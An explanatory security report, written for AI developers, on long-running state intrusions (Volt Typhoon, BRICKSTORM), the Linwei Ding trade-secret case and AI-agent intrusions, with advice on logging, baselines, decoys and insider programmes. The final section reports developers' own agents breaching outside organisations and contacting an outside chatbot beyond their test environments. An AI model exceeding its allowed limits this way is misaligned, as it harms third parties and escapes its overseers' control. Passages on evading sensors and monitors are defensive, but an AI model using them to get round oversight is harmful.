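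The group repeatedly steals the database of usernames and scrambled passwords from domain controllers, the servers that handle logins on a Windows network. It probably copied this database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. Fresh copies let the group keep its access when staff change their passwords. At one water organisation, the intruders moved between servers for nine months and reached one with saved connection settings that may have let them into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

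Much of this activity left records. When someone copies the password database, Windows can write entries in an application log, which tends to survive longer than the security log. CISA advises defenders to assume that an intruder has been present for a long time and to check these older entries. Volt Typhoon deleted some logs to hide its activity, but Windows also makes an entry when someone clears the security log. CISA advises investigating every such entry, since administrators seldom have a reason to clear that log.

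The intruders also read logs, and on one domain controller they exported the records of successful logins, apparently to learn who normally signed in and when. Sending logs to a separate system keeps an intruder from destroying the only copy, though the intruder can still read the copies left behind.

### Telling an intruder from an administrator

Detecting an intruder who behaves like an administrator requires knowing how administrators behave. In the joint guide *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, CISA (2024) and its partners found that many security teams did not know this, partly because they worked separately from IT staff. Many also relied on endpoint sensors without adjusting them to the network. A sensor's maker may assume that built-in tools are safe, and administrators sometimes ask for exemptions so that the sensor doesn't block their work. Default logging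 settings often leave out the details needed to distinguish an administrator's command from an intruder's.

The agencies recommend sending detailed logs to a central store where nobody can alter them, then using those logs to build baselines, which describe normal activity. For an administrator's account, a baseline would include the usual tools and commands, the hours of use, and the machines the account connects to. The baseline for an account that a program uses can be much narrower. For example, a backup should run at the same time and between the same machines every night. Software then compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alert when they differ.

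Baselines have two weaknesses against a group like Volt Typhoon. An intruder who has studied the staff can keep to their habits, for example by working only during office hours. And if the intruder was already inside when the company built the baseline, the software will treat the intrusion as normal. After five years inside, most of the recorded activity would date from after the break-in.

Fixed rules about what is allowed avoid the second problem and reduce the first. The guide advises letting accounts that control a whole Windows network log in only to domain controllers. It also recommends choosing a small set of administration tools, logging their use in detail, and blocking or alerting on all others. Such rules lower the false-alarm rate, which mattered most in the base-rate calculation. If administrators may log in to servers only from 20 dedicated workstations, an alert on logins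 from anywhere else might raise a few false alarms a day, when somebody forgets the rule, instead of the 1,000 in that calculation. An intruder who took over one of the 20 workstations would not trigger the alert, so those machines need closer monitoring than the rest.

The guide also recommends hunting, in which analysts search the records for intruders without waiting for an alert. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual summary of investigations by the Google-owned firm Mandiant, suggests sorting authorised activity so that the rare cases stand out. In the earlier example, the systems that hold all the weights handle 1,000 sessions a day. A year of logs contains 365,000 sessions, but these might involve only 300 combinations of account and machine. At five minutes each, an analyst could check every combination in 25 hours, starting with the rarest. A developer could easily do this every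 quarter. It would expose an account that read the weights just once from an unusual machine, which an alert rule might have missed.

A company can hunt for intruders only in the logs it has kept. In August 2024, CISA (2024) announced a companion guide on event logging, prompted by the growth of living off the land. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists four factors in that guide: a logging policy that the organisation has approved, central access to logs, secure storage, and a strategy for detecting the relevant threats. *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2024), a CISA fact sheet, advises leaders of infrastructure organisations whose teams lack the logs to ask what resources those teams need.

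None of this guarantees detection. The agencies write that there is "no foolproof solution", and CISA's red teams often use the same publicly known techniques without defenders noticing.

### Backdoors where no sensor runs

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that runs on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) described intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. They attribute the campaign to UNC5221, the group that left traces at MITRE, and to closely related groups with suspected links to China.

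The intruders chose machines that cannot run ordinary endpoint sensors and that companies often leave out of their inventories and central logging. They usually targeted VMware's virtualisation software, both the hosts that run virtual machines and vCenter, the server that manages them. In several cases the intruders first put BRICKSTORM on a network appliance, then logged in to vCenter with valid credentials, probably captured on the appliance.

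Control of vCenter let the intruders copy a server without logging in to it, so even a working endpoint sensor on that server could have missed the copying. In at least two cases they cloned the virtual machines of important systems, such as domain controllers and password vaults. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never started, and they could take files straight from the copied disk. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruders cloned a domain controller at 03:37 and deleted the clone 28 minutes later.

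Yet vCenter recorded the cloning, including the account that ordered it and the name of the server. It also recorded that the intruders created a temporary administrator account, used it to install BRICKSTORM, and deleted it within 13 minutes. A machine without a sensor may therefore still produce good telemetry, and the failure is in not collecting or examining it. If defenders had forwarded these logs to a central system, they could have set a simple alert for anyone cloning a domain controller and deleting the copy within half an hour, since few companies have an innocent reason to do this.

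The intruders were particularly interested in email. They used applications with permission to read any mailbox to target developers, system administrators and people whose work touched on China's economic or intelligence interests. They also logged in to internal code stores and downloaded whole repositories. Yoder and colleagues think that code from technology companies could help the group find new flaws to exploit, and that software providers gave it a way to reach their customers. An AI developer resembles both kinds of victim because it has valuable files of its own and holds its customers' data.

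Investigators often could not tell how the intruders got in, because the average intrusion lasted longer than the victims kept their logs. Traces from one victim were little help at the next, because Mandiant never saw the group reuse a malware sample or the internet domains that controlled it. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM before investigators looked, and it was found only in old backups. Backups can therefore preserve evidence from before the logs begin, at least for files that were on the machine when it was backed up.

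After one victim had begun its investigation, the intruders installed another copy of the backdoor, set to stay silent until a date months later. Several quiet weeks after a clean-up are therefore weak evidence that the intruders have gone.

CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint analysis with the NSA and Canada's cyber agency, appeared on 4 December 2025. The Record's *CISA, NSA warn of China’s BRICKSTORM malware after incident response efforts* reports that the analysis drew on eight samples from victims, that the hackers had attacked governments in several countries, and that CISA would not say whether American federal agencies were among the victims. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint malware analysis report on Brickstorm backdoor* attributes the activity to Chinese state hackers and places most of it in government and information technology organisations. At one victim,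 according to DefendEdge's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Use BRICKSTORM Malware Across Public Sector*, the intruders started on a web server in the zone between the internet and the internal network, then moved to vCenter.

The agencies added three more samples on 19 December. WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *CISA and Partners Release Update to Malware Analysis Report BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), dates a further update to 12 February 2026. ThreatCluster's *CISA, NSA, and Canadian Cyber Centre Update Brickstorm Malware Analysis* describes new variants written in Rust, unlike the original. Signatures written for the old version may miss these variants, but a rule that flags unexpected cloning would work whatever language the backdoor used.

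ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, also carries a 2026 headline about Chinese hackers exploiting a flaw that made VMware's host software log too little. The flaw was officially rated low severity. If the report is right, a developer that prioritizes patches by severity score could leave such a flaw unpatched for months, even though it relies on those logs to monitor its hosts.

Other groups have since used similar hiding places. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes espionage groups that collect passwords using the traffic-recording functions built into routers and other network devices, so they may never need to touch a workstation. Kutscher also cites a group that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Dell's RecoverPoint, a product for recovering virtual machines. He estimates that intruders now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out, so even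 a company that patches immediately needs a way to detect intruders.

### What the median leaves out

Security firms usually report dwell time as a median, the middle value when cases are ranked by length. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, but the figures for particular kinds of case vary widely. The two figures split by who noticed the intrusion first come from a summary on longform.social.

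| Intrusions | Typical dwell time |
|---|---|
| All Mandiant investigations, 2025 | 14 days (median) |
| Victim found the intrusion itself | 9 days (median) |
| An outside party told the victim | 25 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities | 122 days (median) |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) |

The BRICKSTORM figure is an average, which a few very long intrusions can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians.

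Mandiant found that victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52 per cent of its 2025 investigations. Outside parties told the victim in 34 per cent, down from 43 per cent the year before, and the intruders did in the remaining 14 per cent. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, unlike ransomware criminals, who eventually have to do so to demand payment and were the first to tell the victim in 44 per cent of such cases.

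Crime therefore pulls the overall median down. Financially motivated groups made up 41 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, and espionage groups 16 per cent. These are shares of groups, not investigations, but suppose that 16 of every 100 investigations also concerned espionage. If all 16 intruders had stayed longer than the median, the median would be the same whether they had stayed for four months or ten years, because the middle case would still be among the other 84.

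Looking at espionage alone removes that problem but leaves a larger one, because the median can include only intrusions that someone has found. Suppose victims discover five of ten state intrusions, after 60, 90, 122, 200 and 393 days, and the other five continue for years. The published median would be 122 days, while the true median for all ten would be more than 393. The intruders who hide best are the least likely to be counted. Researchers cannot correct for this because no one knows how many intrusions remain hidden.

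Missing logs can also make an intrusion look shorter than it was, as may have happened when Storm-0558 broke into email accounts. Mandiant also reports that intruders alter file dates.

At least one bias works in the opposite direction and could make the overall median too high for ordinary intrusions. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may never hire an outside investigator, so Mandiant probably sees fewer of the quickest detections. For a developer worried about the best state groups, 122 days is still better read as a minimum than as a typical value.

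A developer also cannot count on an outsider to report the theft of its weights. Outsiders often discover stolen passwords and customer records when criminals sell or use them, but they would notice very little if an intelligence service ran a stolen model on its own computers.

Many common log retention periods are shorter than these dwell times. Mandiant calls the usual 90 days insufficient and recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year. The current US federal logging rule also sets a minimum of one year, but that is 28 days shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. The previous rule's 30 months would have covered an intrusion of that length, but not the start of a five-year intrusion by Volt Typhoon.

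### The unwatched machines in a training cluster

A training cluster consists of thousands of processors, the servers that hold them, and equipment for networking, storage and management. A developer could put an endpoint sensor on every server and still have none on much of the other equipment. The table lists components that commonly lack sensors, what an intruder could gain by controlling each one, and how a defender can monitor it from outside. Mandiant's advice covers network devices and hypervisors, and the rows for storage and management controllers extend the same reasoning.

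| Component | What an intruder could gain | What can watch it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Network switches and routers | Copies of passing traffic; a path between separate networks | Administrative logs sent to a central store; traffic records from neighbouring devices; comparison of settings with an approved copy |
| Storage controllers, which manage shared disks | Copies of whole disks, including any with weights | Logs of every copy or backup, checked against planned work; records of how much data leaves storage and where it goes |
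| Management controllers, small computers that control a server even when it is off | The ability to restart a server or change its software | A separate network for these controllers, with a firewall that logs every connection; checks that their built-in software is genuine |
| Hypervisors and their management servers | Clones of servers; virtual machines missing from the inventory | Central logs of cloning, new accounts and remote logins; comparison of registered machines with running ones |

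Companies need an inventory before they do any of this. Yoder and colleagues advise them to start with the appliances that everyone has, such as firewalls, then ask other teams about specialised equipment, and finally search the network for active addresses missing from the sensor reports. That search can turn up old trial equipment or a machine that should have been switched off years ago.

Many of these components are easier to monitor than an office laptop because they have few legitimate reasons to communicate with other systems. A laptop contacts thousands of internet addresses, while a switch's management connection should contact only its manufacturer, for updates and perhaps crash reports, if it needs the internet at all. Yoder and colleagues consider any other outside connection very suspicious. They say the same of logins from an appliance to a Windows computer, apart from a few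 known exceptions. A developer can write these rules in advance, without relying on a learned baseline that an intruder might have contaminated.

Large training runs should also suit baselining, because they can last for weeks and they read data and save the weights in regular patterns. A research cluster is harder to baseline, since staff start new experiments every day and move models around for legitimate reasons. This is another argument for keeping the most valuable weights off research clusters.

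The cloned servers show a gap in the log recommended earlier, which is meant to record every read of the weights. An intruder who copies a whole disk through the storage controller or the hypervisor never opens the weights file, so a log kept by the server's operating system would not record the copy. The developer also needs to log disk copies, backups and transfers between storage systems, and treat each as a possible read of the weights. Encrypting the weights protects a copied disk only while the intruder lacks the key, and the BRICKSTORM intruders also targeted password vaults.

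Monitoring from outside also has limits. An intruder who controls a switch may be able to falsify its records, so the table includes traffic records from neighbouring devices. The connections inside a training cluster also carry far too much data to store in full. A record of which machines exchanged data, and how much, is smaller and would still show terabytes of weights going somewhere unusual, though it might miss a theft spread over many months.

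If monitoring finds a group like Volt Typhoon, removing it will be disruptive. CISA advises victims to assume that the intruders control the whole Windows network, to disconnect it from the internet and to reset every password. A developer whose cluster uses the same login system as its offices might have to interrupt training and the service it sells. Mandiant recommends giving hypervisors and backup systems a login system separate from the company's main one. If the developer did the same for the whole cluster, a stolen office password would not give access to it, and staff could shut down the office network while training continued.

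## The theft of AI trade secrets at Google by Linwei Ding

An employee can reach confidential files without stealing a password or installing a backdoor. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account over almost a year. Google's systems logged the uploads, but the company didn't discover them until almost eight months after they ended. A jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge overturned the espionage convictions in August.

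### What Ding copied

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) is the most detailed public account of the case. It consists of allegations, though a jury later convicted Ding on all seven theft charges. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential material about the hardware, the software and the models they supported.

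Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three covered Google's tensor processing units, the chips it designs for AI, along with the machines and software built around them. Two covered its systems for graphics processors, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The government counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The documents were mostly designs and specifications, and none of the seven categories included model weights.

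Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, he received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, for roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He spent nearly five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023, four weeks after the last upload in the series, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He later circulated a document about plans to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, and he never told Google about either company.

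According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that Google and the prosecutors were turning workplace rules into criminal law. They also said that many of the documents were available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Prosecutors maintained that Google had restricted the secrets to staff who needed them for their work.

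### The records Google held separately

Google had software that monitored certain transfers out of its network. Ding got past it by copying the contents of files into new documents on his work laptop and uploading those. The US Department of Justice says only that this helped him avoid immediate detection. A likely reason is that such software often looks for known files or labels, and a new document may not match either. He also averaged only about three files a day, and reading these documents was normal for someone in his job, so comparing his activity with a baseline might have shown nothing unusual.

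Other records could have raised questions about him, but they were about different parts of his life.

| Record | What it could show | When Google is known to have acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | More than 1,000 files sent to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, and more on 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 for the new uploads; about 29 December for the old ones |
| Badge scans | Ding apparently at his US office on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | About 29 December |
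| Entrance cameras | A colleague scanning Ding's badge on those days | About 29 December |
| Login addresses | Whether his account was in use somewhere other than his office | Not reported |
| Travel | Long stays in China | Not reported |
| Outside work | Senior posts at Rongshu and Zhisuan | About 29 December, for Zhisuan |

Google kept badge scans, login addresses and login confirmations in one database, which software and analysts checked for contradictions. A badge scan in California and a login from Shanghai on the same day should have produced an alert. Prosecutors do not mention such an alert about Ding, even though a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China.

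Google did notice the December uploads, which Ding made from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Google apparently accepted this without checking for earlier uploads, since it found those only three weeks later. In the meantime, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

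On about 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his network activity history and checked the camera footage only after learning this. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and later found more than 1,000 of the files still in his first account.

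The search worked because Google had kept its logs. If Google had kept only 180 days of logs, the search would have found none of the 2022–23 uploads, and with a year of logs it would have missed the first seven months. But Google could also have searched the logs on 8 December. A developer could require a search of everything a person has sent out after any confirmed upload to a personal account, whatever explanation the person gives.

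### What the court found about China

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 and upheld his seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria wrote that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that, while Ding was taking the files between May 2022 and April 2023, he meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would.

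The dates in that finding matter because prosecutors' evidence that Ding sought ties with the Chinese state dated from late 2023. He applied to a government talent programme that December, for example, and a Zhisuan memo listed government agencies among its intended customers. At a hearing in June, the judge said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Ding had downloaded the documents to his own laptop in December, but the judge said prosecutors had not presented that to the jury as a theft.

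Prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the ruling as a failure to prove that. In an earlier order reported by Courthouse News Service, Chhabria had ruled that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and they failed to do so. The ruling that overturned the espionage convictions does not establish that China gained nothing from the theft.

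On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller reports as $2,500 and Mint as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that invested in it and on three linked companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

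### How a state can use a company's staff

Ding's case is therefore weak evidence of state recruitment, but it shows one way a state could benefit without recruiting anyone. The US Department of Justice describes Chinese talent programmes as offering salaries, research funds or laboratory space to people who bring back knowledge from abroad. A government that advertises such rewards can wait for volunteers. It may have no contact with them until after they have taken the files, so the victim would have no earlier secret meetings or payments to discover.

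A buyer can also work through a broker. According to US authorities cited in The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, Peter Williams, an Australian former general manager at an American defence contractor, sold hacking tools to a Russian company called Operation Zero. The tools were reportedly meant only for the US government and certain allies. North Korea instead gets its own people hired, like the IT workers Mandiant has investigated.

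An intelligence service that wanted model weights could try any of these methods or threaten an employee's relatives. A recruited employee could save the service months of work without copying the weights, by sharing a password or leaving a monitoring alert switched off.

### What an insider programme adds

An insider programme brings together the security, personnel, legal and building staff who each see part of an employee's conduct. Network monitoring might reveal an upload but can't reveal an undeclared job at a competitor.

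Suppose a company has 10,000 honest employees. In a given quarter, 3 per cent upload something questionable to a personal account, 4 per cent have a badge record that doesn't match their logins, and 1 per cent have undeclared outside work. Investigating every signal would mean about 800 cases. If the signals are independent, only about 19 people would show two or more of them, and probably nobody would show all three. The company could properly investigate everyone with two or more signals, and that group could well include someone like Ding.

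These percentages are invented, and real signals are not fully independent. For example, someone on a long family visit abroad may work from there and send files to a personal account for convenience. Joining records still reduces false alarms much more than adding a second upload detector, which would mostly flag the same innocent people.

Reducing the number of people with access leaves an intelligence service fewer people to recruit and makes unusual access easier to notice. If thousands of people can open a design document, as Ding's lawyers suggested, a log of who opened it doesn't narrow the list of suspects much.

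Colleagues can also notice things that logs don't record. RAND cites a US defence study in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40 per cent of cases where someone was convicted of taking data out. That figure may be too high for thieves in general, since some of these people could have been caught because colleagues suspected them, and people remember odd behaviour more readily after a conviction. Even at 40 per cent, most reports would concern innocent people. If a company had 5,000 staff, including two thieves, and colleagues noticed something worrying about 2 per cent of the innocent staff, they would have concerns about roughly 100 innocent people and an average of 0.8 thieves. A report therefore justifies checking other records, but not accusing anyone.

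A colleague at Google knowingly helped Ding pretend to be in the office by scanning his badge. The colleague may have thought it was a harmless favour, perhaps to hide a long holiday. Companies could use this example in training, since few people would guess that scanning a friend's badge might conceal a theft.

### Privacy, nationality and trust

Such a programme can expose an illness, a relationship or a job search by combining records of badge scans, travel and outside work. A company can limit the harm by excluding private messages and medical records, and by hiding names until several signals coincide and a second person approves a closer look. It can also apply the strictest monitoring only to people who can access the weights. They would have less privacy than their colleagues, but the company could tell them this before they took the job.

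The United States has a recent history of suspecting people because of their nationality. The Justice Department's China Initiative led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin and drew criticism from rights groups before the Biden administration ended it in 2022, The Wire China reports. The judge in Ding's own case said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

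The usual reply is that monitoring should look at conduct, such as uploads and undeclared jobs, and ignore where people come from. This is also better security, since a company looking only for Chinese nationals would have missed Williams. But rules about conduct can still have unequal effects. Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, North Korea and Iran, which affects staff with family there far more than others. Limiting access during a trip is defensible because a laptop is at greater risk in those countries, but holding the trip against the employee is much harder to defend and would give staff a reason to hide their travel.

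Lost trust could also make the programme less effective. Employees will probably not report concerns if they think a report will ruin a colleague's career or that the company suspects everyone. Staff could also file reports out of personal grudges. It would help to tell employees what the company monitors, to let them admit small breaches without losing their jobs, and to close most reports with a conversation.

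These costs are easier to justify for model weights than for the chip designs that Ding took. Many engineers need to read chip designs, so protecting them means monitoring a large part of the company. Very few people need to read a whole weights file, so a programme for the weights could monitor a small group closely and leave most other staff alone.

Model weights can also be much larger than the files Ding took. At a generous 100 kilobytes a page, his 14,000 pages would come to 1.4 gigabytes, or about 4 megabytes a day over the 346 days of uploads, which is hard to notice in ordinary traffic. One terabyte of weights over the same period would average nearly 3 gigabytes a day. A limit on outbound data could block or slow that transfer, but it would hardly have affected Ding. Administrators who control the limit and the monitoring could weaken them, so the insider programme should also cover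 these administrators, even if they have no permission to read the weights.

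## Intrusions carried out by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

People did most of the work in every intrusion described so far. Since 2025, state hacking groups have passed much of that work to AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out. Agents have made intrusions faster, more numerous and usually noisier. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their own agents had got into other organisations' systems, in some cases months earlier.

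### The campaign that Anthropic noticed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic saw suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software. It investigated for ten days and notified the affected organisations, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). In November, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used the tool to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

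Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the hackers had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the attack and stepped in at only a handful of decision points. As many as four intrusions succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks*, and in one case Claude searched internal databases and extracted data on its own. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords.

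Anthropic noticed the campaign in its records of how customers used its model. Those records covered all the targets, whereas each victim could see only its own part. Anthropic may have noticed within days, since Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) dates the start of the attack to mid-September, the same time as its detection. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asked how Anthropic had become aware of the attack and how it had identified the group as Chinese. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it at the time.

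The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* reports that some researchers also doubt the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported. Their doubts matter a great deal for estimates of what AI can do, but less for monitoring. Whether Claude did 90 per cent of the work or half of it, the hackers' requests went through Anthropic's servers, where the company could examine them.

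### Models that no provider can watch

Hackers can avoid such examination by running a model themselves. In September 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers linked to China were installing AI models on cloud networks they had breached, which made their activity harder to detect, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). Running a model inside the victim's network avoids both the records that an outside AI provider would have and the traffic between the network and that provider.

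Running an AI model takes processors and memory, which might attract attention at a law firm. But a training or research cluster runs models all day, so an extra one could easily go unnoticed. A developer could look for it by comparing the programs running on each processor with the jobs the cluster's scheduling software assigned there, much as Crumpton and Clancy recommend comparing running virtual machines with registered ones.

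Google also described attackers who took over a cloud machine in the second quarter of 2026 and used it to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign in less than six hours. They collected more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Hackers with a stolen key can use a commercial model through somebody else's account, and the provider would record their requests under that customer's name.

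### Artex and the breaches at US agencies

Artex is a program for running AI agents that test a network's security by attacking it. A Chinese engineer released it as free, open-source software in July 2026 for companies to test their own systems. The operator sets a goal, and the agents plan and carry out the steps. Artex has no AI model of its own and can connect to almost any, so its use is not visible in any single company's telemetry, Microsoft warned, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). The engineer withdrew the program on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

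On 24 November, the New York Times reported that the CIA and at least two other US spy agencies had recently discovered a breach of a system they use to analyse public information. On 4 December, it reported that officials were now "more confident" that hackers linked to China had carried out this intrusion and two others, at the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reprints the first article, and Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* summarises the second. Some claims in these articles are much better supported than others.

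| Claim | Who had made it by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| State-backed groups use Artex | Microsoft, which named several Chinese and North Korean groups |
| Hackers have used such tools in numerous incidents at US federal agencies | CISA, which named no victims and no country |
| Someone hacked the FBI's national crime database | President Trump appeared to confirm it, and the director of national intelligence said that the FBI was dealing with an incident |
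| Someone breached the spy agencies' analysis system but exposed no classified material | Unnamed officials and other people familiar with the matter |
| Hackers linked to China carried out the three intrusions, using Artex | Unnamed officials, who think it likely; the Chinese embassy rejected the accusation |

Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI had warned about Artex on 13 November but did not connect the tool to the breaches at US agencies or blame China for them. The agencies have not said publicly which records revealed the intrusions or how long the hackers had been inside. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that officials and specialists found so many simultaneous intrusions unusual. Hackers may have broken into more systems that autumn, but agencies may also have found more intrusions because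 they looked harder after the FBI's warning.

### What security firms saw of Artex

Security firms have published more about detection than the agencies have. CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint sensors, reported on 29 October that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda had been using Artex since 17 October against more than 200 organisations, including American semiconductor companies. The report came 12 days after the first known attack, which is extremely quick for an espionage campaign. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) also cites a count of about 140 compromised targets, which includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

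CrowdStrike had recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions to the agents. In an earlier case, it traced attacks on South Korean banks to a server where the attacker had left session histories in open folders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). CrowdStrike thought this attacker was after money. Researchers learn most about attackers who leave such records exposed, so the published cases probably make the use of AI agents look easier to detect than it is.

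In the transcripts, the operator also told agents to list which machines had endpoint sensors, and in one case to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. The 1,000-machine example assumed that a careful intruder would find the gaps in a developer's monitoring. A group with agents can now find such gaps in hundreds of networks at once.

A person was still in charge of the campaign, however. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. He regarded the campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers.

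### Noisy attacks and quiet ones

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a hacker working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while the Artex AI framework could exceed 1,500. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that such tools "trade stealth for speed", because they generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the centre also warned that later tools might be built for stealth. Hackers can easily change their internet addresses, so Microsoft advises looking for behaviour such as bursts of varied requests and very rapid retries.

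Microsoft's own investigation of Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, shows the limits of that advice. Between 10 and 14 October, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute, and no successful ones. Yet the group gained privileged access to cloud systems at several organisations by using stolen credentials linked to a backup service sold by the software company ConnectWise, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Customers had already given the backup application permission to access their systems, so the hackers did not need anyone's password.

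A defender who watched only for bursts of activity could have missed the successful attack, though they would have seen the failed one. For a developer, this means treating the credentials of outside applications like those of staff, by logging what each one reads and raising an alert when it reads something new.

More attacks also raise the base rate, and with it the share of alarms that are genuine. In the earlier example, one of a million daily sessions was malicious and the detector raised about 1,000 false alarms a day. If automated attacks add another 100 malicious sessions, roughly 100 of 1,100 alarms will be genuine, or 9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Analysts would then have more reason to trust the detector. But about 99 of the genuine alarms would come from clumsy attacks and only one from the careful spy, and stopping the clumsy attacks may make the team complacent.

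Decoys avoid much of this problem. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre advises deploying them against these tools because agents in a hurry will probably touch them, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes decoys designed for agents, which would also reveal how the agents operate. A developer could store a file of random numbers under the name of a new model and raise an alarm whenever anyone opens it. False alarms would be very rare because hardly anyone would have an honest reason to open the file. The decoy would also work against slow intruders, but it would miss an intruder who already knew where the real weights were.

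Bursts of activity are a weaker sign of intrusion at an AI developer than elsewhere, because the developer's own agents also issue commands very quickly. If those agents share accounts with staff, an intruder's agents could be mistaken for them. Giving each agent its own account, restricted to the machines its task requires, would make it possible to tell them apart. It would also help the developer trace what its own agents have done, which became a problem in 2026.

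### Developers' own agents outside their test environments

AI developers test their models' hacking skills in closed environments. In several cases in 2026, agents acted outside the environments developers had set up for tests or training.

| What happened | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
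| OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, a US public health insurance programme | June | OpenAI learned of it in August |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the run |

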